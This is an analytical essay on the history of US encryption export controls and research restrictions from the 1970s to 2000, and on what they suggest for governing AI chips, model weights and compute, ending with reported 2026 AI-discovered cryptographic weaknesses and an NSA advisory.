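# What the fights over cryptography controls show about governing AI computing power

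## What was controlled then, and what is proposed now

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the 1970s to 2000, the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, mainly by requiring a licence to export it. It dropped most of those limits in January 2000. Since October 2022, it has restricted exports of the chips that companies use to train advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, officials and some of the companies have proposed further controls on chips, on finished AI models and on customers who rent computing power. Debates about the new controls often refer to the old ones, usually as a warning. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, called the encryption rules a cautionary tale for AI. Whether the warning applies depends a good deal on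 what is being controlled, because software is much harder to stop at a border than chips.

### Keys and eavesdroppers

An encryption system combines a procedure, called the algorithm, with a key, which is a string of bits (ones and zeros). If the algorithm has no hidden shortcut, an eavesdropper can only try one key after another. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares this to a burglar trying every combination on a well-made safe, and estimates how much the search would cost.

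A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, and someone trying them one by one will on average find the right one halfway through. Each extra bit therefore doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard of 1977, has 65,536 times as many. At late-1995 prices, a $400 card of off-the-shelf chips would find a 40-bit key in five hours, at about eight cents a key. A 56-bit key would take three hours on $300,000 worth of custom chips, or six minutes on $10 million worth. At that rate, the $10 million machine would need roughly 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> years to find a 128-bit key, about four million times the age of the universe. Yet encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key.

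So a limit on key length in bits capped the computing power an eavesdropper would need, and the protection it left shrank each year as chips got cheaper. "Strong encryption" here means encryption whose keys are too long for any available computer to find by trying them all. "Export-grade" encryption is encryption that companies deliberately weakened, usually to 40 bits, so they could sell it abroad.

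Until the 1970s, two parties had to agree on a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages, which was practical for an army but not for a shop with a million customers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each user has a pair of related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key opens it. The private key can also produce a digital signature that anyone can check. In practice, computers use the public-key method to exchange a short secret key, then use that key to encrypt the traffic. Blaze and colleagues noted that public-key systems need keys at least ten times as long as secret-key systems do for the same protection.

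Intelligence agencies and police both had reasons to dislike all this. Intelligence agencies, above all the National Security Agency (NSA), intercept foreign communications in bulk, and their equipment must select the messages worth recording within a fraction of a second. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, pointed out that even weak encryption interferes with this sorting if enough people use it. (Both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Diffie was hardly neutral, but on this point they were explaining the agencies' side.) Police had a narrower worry. They tap telephones under court orders and search records under warrants, and encryption could leave them with data they could not read. They wanted "exceptional access", meaning any built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data without the user's key. One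 form is key escrow, in which someone stores a copy of the key for the government to obtain with legal authority.

A committee that Congress had asked to study the question accepted these interests as legitimate, along with individual privacy and business secrets. In the summary of its report for the National Academies, it also objected to the usual picture of privacy against security, because encryption can prevent crime by stopping the theft of trade secrets and can protect the country by securing a power grid or a bank.

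### Licences, lists and conversations

No US law restricted the use of encryption at home, and Diffie and Landau recalled no serious effort to get Congress to pass one. Export rules still left many US customers with weak encryption, because the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and it was expensive to build a strong version for home and a weak one for export.

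The committee's full report, the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), gave two purposes for the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials already recognised that they would eventually lose some of their ability to listen in. The other was to let the government watch and influence commercial products, since companies had to explain a product to the government before they could export it. Both purposes are more modest than keeping encryption out of foreign hands for good, and it is only fair to judge the policy by them.

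An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product abroad, often to a named customer for a stated use. The United States ran two systems of them. The State Department kept the Munitions List, for military goods, and the Commerce Department kept the Commerce Control List, for "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses. Encryption began on the first list, and which list a product was on mattered enormously to its maker. The National Research Council compared the two as they stood in 1996:

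| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| What the list covers | Broad categories of goods that are military in character | Goods above stated performance figures |
| Time allowed for a decision | As long as necessary | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | General, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a barred country |
| Comparable foreign products | The State Department may ignore them | The Commerce Department must consider them |
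| Review by a judge | No | Yes |
| Regular review of what is listed | No | Yes |

Under a 1992 agreement with industry, mass-market software with keys no longer than 40 bits could move from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's if it used one of two approved algorithms. To check, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, and the company's product had to return the correct scrambled result. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter but never in the *Federal Register*, where agencies publish their rules, so officials could change them without asking for public comment.

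Under the munitions rules, showing encryption software or technical data to a foreign national counted as an export even inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, an overview for Congress, explained that a researcher who discussed advanced cryptography at an American conference with foreigners in the audience could face severe penalties for not getting a licence first. In American law, a requirement to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, and courts are especially suspicious of those.

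Public-key cryptography appeared in 1976 and the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and the NSA soon tried, with little success, to gain some control over research in the field. The State Department eased its licensing in small steps through the 1980s, and the 40-bit agreement followed in 1992. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, a device with escrowed keys that few adopted. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, though without the duty to consider foreign products, and offered easier exports of 56-bit products to companies that promised to build in key recovery. The administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that key length would largely cease to matter, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. They let companies sell retail products of any strength abroad after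 a single technical review, except to seven countries that the US listed as sponsors of terrorism.

### Why chips

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights step by step as it works through training data. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the file, making it an "open-weight" model that anyone can download, alter and run without asking the developer.

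"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run a model. People count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. The figure cited most often in US policy is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to notify the government of any training run above that total. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under twelve days.

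"Compute governance" means using control over chips and data centres, or knowledge of them, to regulate AI. Tim Hwang drew attention to this possibility in 2018. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the first full case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They observed that models had improved fairly predictably as developers spent more compute on them, and that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Data and algorithms matter too, but people can copy both at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues argued that chips are different in four ways.

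Large collections of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of the leading chips of 2023 drew more than 25 megawatts, as much as many thousands of American homes, and sat in a building that needed permits and heavy cooling. Chips are also excludable, because whoever has a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Very few firms make them. At the time, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines that TSMC relied on.

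Each of these has a weak spot, and Sastry and colleagues named most of them. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. If developers learn to spread training over many small sites, large buildings will no longer reveal it. More chip suppliers can also emerge, and China was already making more advanced chips than many had expected. The count of operations is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, made this last point most forcefully. Developers had begun to get large gains from extra training after the main run, and many thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models although they were plainly among the best available. Ball also noted that today's frontier models soon become ordinary, so a fixed threshold ends up covering small firms that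 nobody meant to regulate. Like the 40-bit limit, such a threshold stays the same while computing gets cheaper.

The larger gap in hardware controls comes after training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips, and a published or stolen file of weights can be copied anywhere. They rated trained models low for detectability and only medium for excludability. Their example of how hard it is to govern an algorithm was the government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an early public-key cryptography method. Vermeer similarly warned against any policy that depends heavily on stopping the spread of software or model weights, and added that hardware controls may fail too if people can one day build dangerous models on general-purpose computers. Advocates of chip controls and Vermeer, who gives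 the best-known sceptical reading of the encryption story, therefore agree that the spread of trained models is hard to stop. The open question between them is how long advanced AI will continue to need hardware that is scarce and easy to find.

### Four kinds of proposal

The proposals now in circulation differ in what they take hold of.

Some controls on AI computing power restrict the sale of chips. The US rule of 7 October 2022 barred selling Chinese organisations the chips most useful for AI and limited exports of the equipment for making them. A more ambitious proposal would build the control into the chips, with a component that reports each chip's location or security status.

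Other controls restrict a model's weights or access to the model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models, and another order on AI models followed in June 2026. These controls most closely resemble the old limits on encryption software.

A third approach is to require developers to get a license before starting a large training run. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues set out a version of it in 2023. Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about large runs, without requiring them to wait for permission. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

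The last kind monitors who uses compute. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so a buyer that the export rules bar from importing chips may still be able to rent them. The 2023 order therefore called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. Banks have similar "know your customer" duties.

These controls affect very different groups of people. Chip rules mostly affect a few manufacturers and their customers. Rules on model weights affect anyone who might publish a model, and customer checks collect information about people nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

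### Two tests

Two questions apply to all these controls, old and new. The first is feasibility, meaning whether the control keeps the technology from the people it targets for long enough to matter. Foreign sellers, copying and smuggling can all weaken a control. Lost sales can too, because a buyer that an American company has to turn away may buy from a foreign rival and help fund its growth.

The second test is how much a control harms civil liberties. Privacy depends on whose messages or activities the government can see, and whether anyone else could use the same means of access. Free expression depends on whether people need permission before they publish or teach. Due process depends on whether someone who is refused permission can learn the reason and challenge it in court, which they could not do under the Munitions List. A control may pass one test and fail the other. If it fails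 the first, any harm to civil liberties is worse because the public gets little in return.

The evidence on these questions is very uneven. Government documents show what officials expected. Market surveys show whether foreign buyers could get the same thing elsewhere, but not whether the people the agencies worried about did. Comparing cases, such as officials' requests to cryptographers in the late 1970s and again in 2026, can suggest why researchers cooperated or refused, but two cases cannot settle the cause. Court rulings establish what the government may not do, at least within the court's jurisdiction. A security analysis can find a flaw in a government access system before anyone builds it, but only an observed failure, years later, shows that a weakness ended up in real products. Official statistics, such as counts of how often encryption defeated police wiretaps, can be used to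 check claims of danger. Enforcement records count the violations that officials caught, and estimates of the ones they missed vary widely.

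## Why export limits on strong encryption collapsed by 2000: documents and market surveys

Between 1992 and 2000 the US government loosened its export rules for encryption at least five times. The published rules record what changed and when, but they are much less useful for learning why, because officials listed nearly the same goals when they kept the limits as when they dropped them. Better evidence on the causes comes from market surveys, from public contests to crack keys of the lengths the rules allowed, and from a 1996 study whose members heard the government's classified arguments.

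### From 40 bits to any length

Until 1983 every encryption product needed its own export licence from the State Department. Over the next decade the department eased the rules for the products that worried it least. Some of these only confirmed a user's identity or detected tampering, without hiding messages. Others were built solely for banking, and they could hide messages using keys of any length. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the licensing chapter of its report to Congress, security officials accepted that the world's financial system deserved strong protection. Banks were also the main customers for encryption at the time.

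The 1992 export allowance for mass-market software with 40-bit keys came from an agreement with the Software Publishers Association. The council's committee looked for an analysis supporting the number 40, found none, and attributed it to political bargaining. The terms also required that customers be unable to change the encryption method or lengthen the keys. Officials claimed control even over programs that contained no encryption if they had a "socket" where a customer could add it, although the regulations did not mention such programs. One large vendor told the committee it was reluctant to build software in separate modules, which is ordinary good practice, because it feared that an interface between modules would fail the review.

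These rules were written for companies with products to sell, but Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave his encryption program away. The program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), encrypts email with public-key cryptography. Someone else posted it to a Usenet newsgroup, an early kind of internet discussion board, where people abroad could copy it. By 1993 Zimmermann was under criminal investigation for possible breaches of the export laws. The Justice Department closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging him.

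Even the meaning of "export" was unclear. The committee found no official document establishing who had exported a program when an American put it on an American computer and a foreigner downloaded it. The closest was a 1994 letter in which the State Department seemed to accept such postings if the directory's name changed every few minutes and a notice reserved the software for users in the United States and Canada.

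The National Research Council saw a rationale for the Zimmermann case, which critics called harassment. Two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but twenty million might. The regulations did not account for how many people used a program, so officials relied on their broad power over exports. On that reading, the policy aimed to keep strong encryption from becoming common, and its use by a few determined people abroad did not mean the policy had failed.

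In December 1996 control over commercial encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), from the department's licensing office, the Bureau of Export Administration, set out the terms. For two years, a company could export 56-bit products if it filed a business plan for developing or selling products with key recovery. The permission expired every six months, and renewal depended on whether the company had met the milestones in its plan. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length after one review, provided they let officials with legal authority read the text "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user".

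In the executive order behind the rule, President Clinton also determined that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts about those products were too sensitive for public disclosure or judicial review. Exporters therefore came under the Commerce Department's list but could not use the most useful argument it normally allowed, that customers could buy the same thing in another country, such as Switzerland.

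The next changes relaxed the limits for particular types of customer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), published that September, let companies sell general-purpose products of any key length to banks and other financial institutions in listed countries. At the end of December, the bureau's second *Encryption Items* rule (1998) eased sales to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, insurers, health organisations, online merchants and some other foreign firms. Companies that exported key-recovery products no longer had to submit business plans.

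On 16 September 1999 the administration stopped setting different encryption export rules for private customers in different industries. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) let any of them buy encryption with keys of any length after a technical review, except in the seven countries still barred. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) set out the detailed rule the following January. A company could ship to private customers 30 days after filing a complete application unless the bureau objected. Foreign governments could buy retail products freely, but more specialised products still needed a licence.

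The January rule, issued seven years after the PGP investigation became known, let anyone publish encryption source code (the form of a program that people can read and edit) without a review if they charged no fee for its commercial use. They only had to email the bureau a copy of the code or its web address. Posting the code where anyone could download it no longer counted as knowingly exporting it to a barred country.

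### What a short key was worth

While the government adjusted its rules, outsiders measured how much protection the permitted keys gave. The National Research Council described the first two searches below. RSA Data Security, which sold encryption and disliked the limits, set the later ones as prize contests.

| Date | Key length | Who searched | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a French researcher | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
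| January 1996 | 40 bits | An undergraduate at MIT | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | DESCHALL, a volunteer project | Thousands of volunteers' computers | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | distributed.net, another volunteer project | Tens of thousands of volunteers' computers | 39 days |
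| July 1998 | 56 bits | Electronic Frontier Foundation | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The foundation and distributed.net together | The same machine and nearly 100,000 computers | 22 hours |

Doligez targeted a made-up order that someone had sent to Netscape's online shop in the browser's "secure" mode. He said that many people had access to as much computing power as he had used.

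The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine that could do nothing except look for keys to the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It tried about 90 billion a second. The time to try every key of *n* bits at that speed is 2<sup>*n*</sup> divided by 9 × 10<sup>10</sup>:

- 40 bits: 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> keys, about 12 seconds
- 56 bits: 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> keys, about 9 days
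- 128 bits: 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> keys, about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> years

The EFF had some luck in finding the key in 56 hours in July 1998, since its machine could try only a quarter of the 56-bit keys in that time. On average it would have needed more than four days. Blaze and colleagues had estimated three hours for $300,000 worth of custom chips, which was too optimistic by a factor of about 30, at least for a small team building its first such machine. The difference hardly mattered to a bank, because a charity could now break 56-bit DES, which the Research Council's committee had judged good enough for most commercial purposes in 1996.

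These searches damaged the bargain with customers, who were supposed to accept 56 bits as real protection. They did not embarrass intelligence agencies, since a breakable key was the reason for allowing the export. Vice President Gore announced the 1998 relaxations two months after the EFF's result, but the timing only suggests that the searches helped bring the limits down.

### A committee with clearances

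Defenders of the controls often told critics that they would agree if they knew what officials knew. The National Research Council's 1996 study is valuable because most members of its committee were given the secret information. Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state, led the 16-person committee. Its members included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA; Martin Hellman, who had helped invent public-key cryptography; and Raymond Ozzie of the software company Iris Associates, who had already testified to Congress for a software trade group about the revenue that the controls put at risk. The Defense and Commerce Departments paid for the work.

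Thirteen of the 16 received security clearances and attended classified briefings. They agreed that the classified details mattered for particular decisions, such as how to treat a given country, but not for the general policy argument. They admitted that they could not know whether an agency had held something back. But several had long experience with the agencies and heard nothing that contradicted that experience, and the agencies had every reason to make their best case.

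The National Research Council found that both sides were partly right about foreign availability. Major powers wrote their own ciphers, which American export rules could not restrict. Hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download an encryption program, but such programs were less convenient than encryption built into a word processor or browser, so fewer people used them. Almost nobody abroad made general-purpose software with encryption built in. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no such product from a foreign manufacturer.

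The committee also read the brochures for some of the foreign products that critics counted. One British product accepted a single-character key, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer. American products were not obviously better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened files protected by four out of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

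The committee could not reliably measure how many sales American companies had lost to export controls. Estimates of the affected market ran from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. One trade association cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while another put $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue at risk. The estimates were difficult partly because it was unclear what to count. A foreign buyer might never invite an American company to bid, or might reject a document-sharing program because of its weak encryption, leaving it unclear whether to count the value of the whole program or only the encryption. Some cases were clear, but nobody had a systematic way to collect them. In one, an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

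Official figures on licensing were also unreliable. National security officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications within days or weeks. Companies replied that they did not apply when officials had warned them in preliminary talks that a product would be rejected, and that these talks could be long but were not counted in official processing times. A very strict system can therefore have an approval rate near 100%. Some companies would speak to the committee only in confidence because they feared that criticism would hurt their next application.

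There was firmer evidence that the controls weakened the encryption Americans used. Netscape offered its browser in two versions. The version sold in shops had keys of up to 128 bits, and the version on the internet, which foreigners could download, had weak encryption. Most Americans chose the download because it was easier. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module, and American customers who wanted stronger encryption had to replace the module. The committee concluded that the controls had weakened many of the products sold in the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) told the committee that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products there.

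The licensing process was hard on applicants in other ways. Officials could classify their reasons for refusing a munitions licence. Until February 1996, Americans needed a temporary export licence to carry an encryption product abroad for personal use. Although this requirement was widely considered pointless, the administration took two years to write an exemption.

Even so, the National Research Council committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually and keeping some of them, a smaller change than the one made in 2000. Under its plan, companies could easily export 56-bit DES. They could export stronger products to approved foreign firms that agreed to hand over readable data on a lawful request. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the security agencies to adapt.

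### Counting foreign products

The best-known survey of foreign encryption began in 1993 at Trusted Information Systems, a security company. By December 1997 it listed 656 products from 29 countries. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the count at George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They posted a call for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of the new entries by searching the web. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the export limits, paid for part of the work. Two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption.

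The researchers found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, an increase of 149 in 17 months. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Japan's total had risen from six to 18. At least 167 products, about one in five, used ciphers that the researchers classed as strong. Triple DES was the most common of these, appearing in at least 123 products, and 54 products used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys. Many of the rest still relied on 56-bit DES.

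These numbers establish that by 1999 a buyer abroad could get strong encryption from many sellers outside the US licensing system. They establish little else, since the survey counted a product with a dozen users the same as a market leader and had no sales figures. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average, but a product's web page is poor evidence of its security. The Research Council's committee had found serious faults in products just by reading their brochures.

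The example of one German company, Brokat, is more persuasive than the total. Hoffman and colleagues took it from a Commerce Department advisory committee. Brokat had entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. About four years after it started, it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. American companies had lost sales of banking software because of the controls, and a survey of encryption products would not have shown that loss.

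### Rival explanations

The lesson for AI chip controls depends on which pressure ended the limits on encryption. Unlike encryption software, chips can't be copied over the internet, but foreign competition and domestic lobbying could undo chip controls as they may have undone the encryption limits.

Software is so easy to copy that export limits could not keep strong encryption from determined people. A disk with an encryption program on it looks like any other disk, and a single copy abroad can supply any number of people. There were also lawful ways around the rules. The National Research Council pointed out that an American company could sell a program without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which would then add it. But PGP was circulating abroad by 1993 and the limits on American companies lasted until 2000, so copying does not explain why officials changed their minds in 1999.

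Foreign competition fits the timing better, since the number of foreign products was still rising. In the January 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration also noted companies' concern that the European Union might soon let encryption move freely among its members, and promised to make sure that American exporters were not at a disadvantage. James Lewis was the Commerce official listed as the contact on both the 1996 and the 2000 rules. In *H200*, a later essay against tight controls on AI chips, he wrote that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the restrictions ended, after which the Americans outcompeted them.

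Lewis was in a good position to know, but he gave no figures, and the two parts of his account are hard to reconcile. The Research Council's committee had feared that a lead in software, once lost, would be very hard to win back. If American firms recovered as fast as Lewis described, they had probably not lost much. Encryption is therefore a weaker warning about lasting commercial damage than he wanted it to be. A lead in chips might be harder to regain, though, because chip factories take far longer to build than software companies.

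The growth of electronic commerce is the explanation that best fits the order in which officials lifted the limits. They lifted them for banks first, then for insurers, health organisations and online shops, and then for everyone, which is roughly the order in which people with money at stake needed encryption on the internet. The software industry lobbied throughout. But the same order would also have suited the police, since banks and insurers keep records and obey court orders, and strong encryption in their hands did investigators little harm.

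Congress was also applying pressure. The Congressional Research Service recorded that committees in both chambers had reported encryption bills in 1999, and that the Senate Commerce Committee had approved one of them without amendment. Neither bill went any further. The threat of legislation may have been empty, or the administration may have acted in time to make a new law unnecessary.

The 1996 policy also depended on other governments supporting a worldwide system of key recovery. Unless they took part, customers could avoid key recovery by buying from rival companies. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued guidelines on cryptography, and European ministers issued a declaration. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, cited both as support for looser controls and for letting users and the market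 shape encryption products. But US allies still supported some controls. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the US and other countries coordinate export controls, agreed to free mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. GILC worried that the agreement might undo some of the earlier loosening.

Lawsuits over the publication of encryption code were moving through the courts at the same time. If they influenced the new rules, they most likely influenced the exemption for published source code. The Bureau of Export Administration, though, attributed that exemption at least partly to the growth of "open source" software development.

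The public documents are not enough to separate these causes, because all of the pressures grew between 1996 and 1999 and the administration's stated aims did not change with its policy. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) described the 1998 policy as serving electronic commerce, law enforcement, national security and privacy. The bureau listed the same four interests in January 2000 for a policy that gave exporters far more. In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, published in *Wired* the day after the 1999 announcement, McCullagh (1999) pointed out that Attorney General Janet Reno had warned Congress about the dangers of encryption as recently as July, and asked why she had changed her mind. Reno and the deputy secretary of defence took part in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), so the departments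 that had fought hardest for the limits were at least willing to be seen ending them.

Security agencies may have used the time the controls gave them to find other ways to read the traffic they cared about most. If the NSA had done so by 1999, it could have given up the limits, and it would not have announced the reason. Commercial pressure and the failure of key recovery abroad seem to explain the timing best, but published rules and market counts cannot rule out this other explanation.

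### What the delay achieved

Defenders of the controls said they aimed only to delay strong encryption, and argued that the controls had kept weak or absent encryption normal around the world for years longer. In 1996 they pointed out that much of the foreign traffic the agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. The National Research Council agreed that the effect was more than trivial, because American companies dominated the world market, the rules plainly limited what they could sell, and few foreign companies offered comparable software with built-in encryption. Vermeer similarly concluded in 2024 that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption but not its use by motivated people. His conclusion adds little independent support, since he relied on the same pages of the council's 1996 report.

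It is harder to tell how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was also rare inside the United States, where anyone could lawfully buy it, which suggests that most people did not care about it yet. But the export rules had also weakened the browsers and operating systems that Americans used, so the home market does not show what would have happened without the rules. Most web pages were still unencrypted more than a decade after the January 2000 rule. Habits and equipment from the 1990s may have outlasted the controls, or cost and indifference may have kept encryption rare anyway. The committee concluded in 1996 that the controls and a lack of demand had most probably both contributed.

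## Government requests to hold back cryptography research: 1977–1981 and 2026 compared

Export rules mostly affected products that companies had already built. In the late 1970s the NSA also tried to slow the research behind those products. In 2026 the NSA asked three AI companies to stop looking for ways to break encryption, according to unnamed people who spoke to several news organisations. Both times the agency relied mainly on requests. A researcher in the 1970s needed little more than paper, whereas AI models that cost a great deal to train now do some of the mathematics. Comparing the two cases is therefore a rough test of whether research is easier to hold back when it depends on large amounts of compute.

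The research was different, which complicates the comparison. The academics of the 1970s were mostly inventing stronger encryption, which threatened the NSA's ability to eavesdrop. The AI companies were finding weaknesses in encryption already in use, which could hurt almost anyone, so the public had more reason to want restraint in 2026.

### Grants, a letter and two patents

Banisar's *Stopping Science* traces the US government's efforts to limit public cryptography to the end of the Second World War. By the mid-1970s those efforts had reached university researchers. According to Secure Messaging Apps, a website about private messaging, the NSA told the National Science Foundation in 1975 that only the NSA conducted cryptography research. The foundation, which awards federal grants to university scientists, was funding some cryptography research at the time. Fred Weingarten, who monitored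 the grants, thought the NSA was in a bureaucratic bind because soldiers and diplomats were no longer the only people who needed very secure communications.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its members might break the arms-export rules by presenting cryptography research at meetings open to foreigners. Martin Hellman and two of his students, Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle, were due to speak at such a meeting at Cornell University that October. After the letter prompted them to consult Stanford University's lawyer, Hellman followed the lawyer's advice and presented the students' work himself, since a long court case could have ruined a career that had barely begun. Nobody prosecuted him. Meyer had written as a private member of the institute, and the NSA said he had acted on his own, so his letter is weak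 evidence of what the agency wanted.

In 1978, the Patent Office ordered two inventors to keep their inventions secret, a power it has under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. One was George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device. The other was Carl Nicolai, who had designed a voice scrambler with some friends. Both men objected publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months. In 1980, officials had to defend the orders in public at House subcommittee hearings.

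Funding gave the NSA another possible way to restrict research. In July and August 1980 its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the National Science Foundation about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA. The letters appear in a history of the dispute in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The NSA wanted to fund some of this research itself, and researchers who took its money might have had to accept its secrecy rules. *The New York Times* reported the story on its front page that August. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the episode to physicists losing their freedom from government controls at Los Alamos and biologists losing theirs with the 1976 rules on genetic engineering.

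### The voluntary review

Inman originally wanted mandatory review of papers before publication. According to the Encryption Compendium, a collection of summaries of encryption policy writing, the NSA asked Congress for a law limiting publication, but the request conflicted with the aims of Congress and the Carter administration. The agency then tried cooperation. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group of more than 20 people from government, industry and universities. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and the author could refuse.

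Davida, who had already received a secrecy order, was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. By 1982 authors had submitted 25 papers "without mishap", according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, and Inman presented the plan to Congress as a model.

Twenty-five papers is a small number, and the count does not show whether the NSA asked for any changes. Authors who expected trouble could have published without showing the NSA their papers first. The absence of conflict may mean that the scheme worked well, or only that it attracted harmless papers.

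The voluntary arrangement was also less voluntary than its name suggested. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982), a television news programme, reported that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had twice told scientists in recent months that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it. In June 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* had described a committee's alternative, under which researchers would only inform the NSA about their work and the agency would have to go to court to stop a paper. The newspaper thought cryptography was less urgent than the approaching war that had led atomic scientists to stop publishing.

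The review scheme faded during the 1980s, for reasons that are much less well documented than its origins. Its limits were clear from the start. An author who ignored it faced no penalty, and it did not cover researchers abroad. The programme in IACR's *Crypto 81 proceedings*, from a 1981 research conference, lists speakers from Britain, West Germany, Sweden and Israel, and an NSA official on a panel. Civilian demand for good encryption was also growing. A 1981 report for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cited electronic payments, trade secrets and confidential records. It recommended that officials take the benefits to civilians into account before restricting research.

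### What is known about 2026

Most internet traffic relies on two kinds of public-key cryptography, RSA and elliptic-curve methods. A large enough quantum computer could break both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore set standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, and organisations are gradually moving to it.

AI companies were still publishing attacks openly that summer. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other was a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The model worked on the HAWK research for about 60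 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

The next findings were more serious. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately, partly because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the warning and the first reactions to it. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed but saw no immediate threat.

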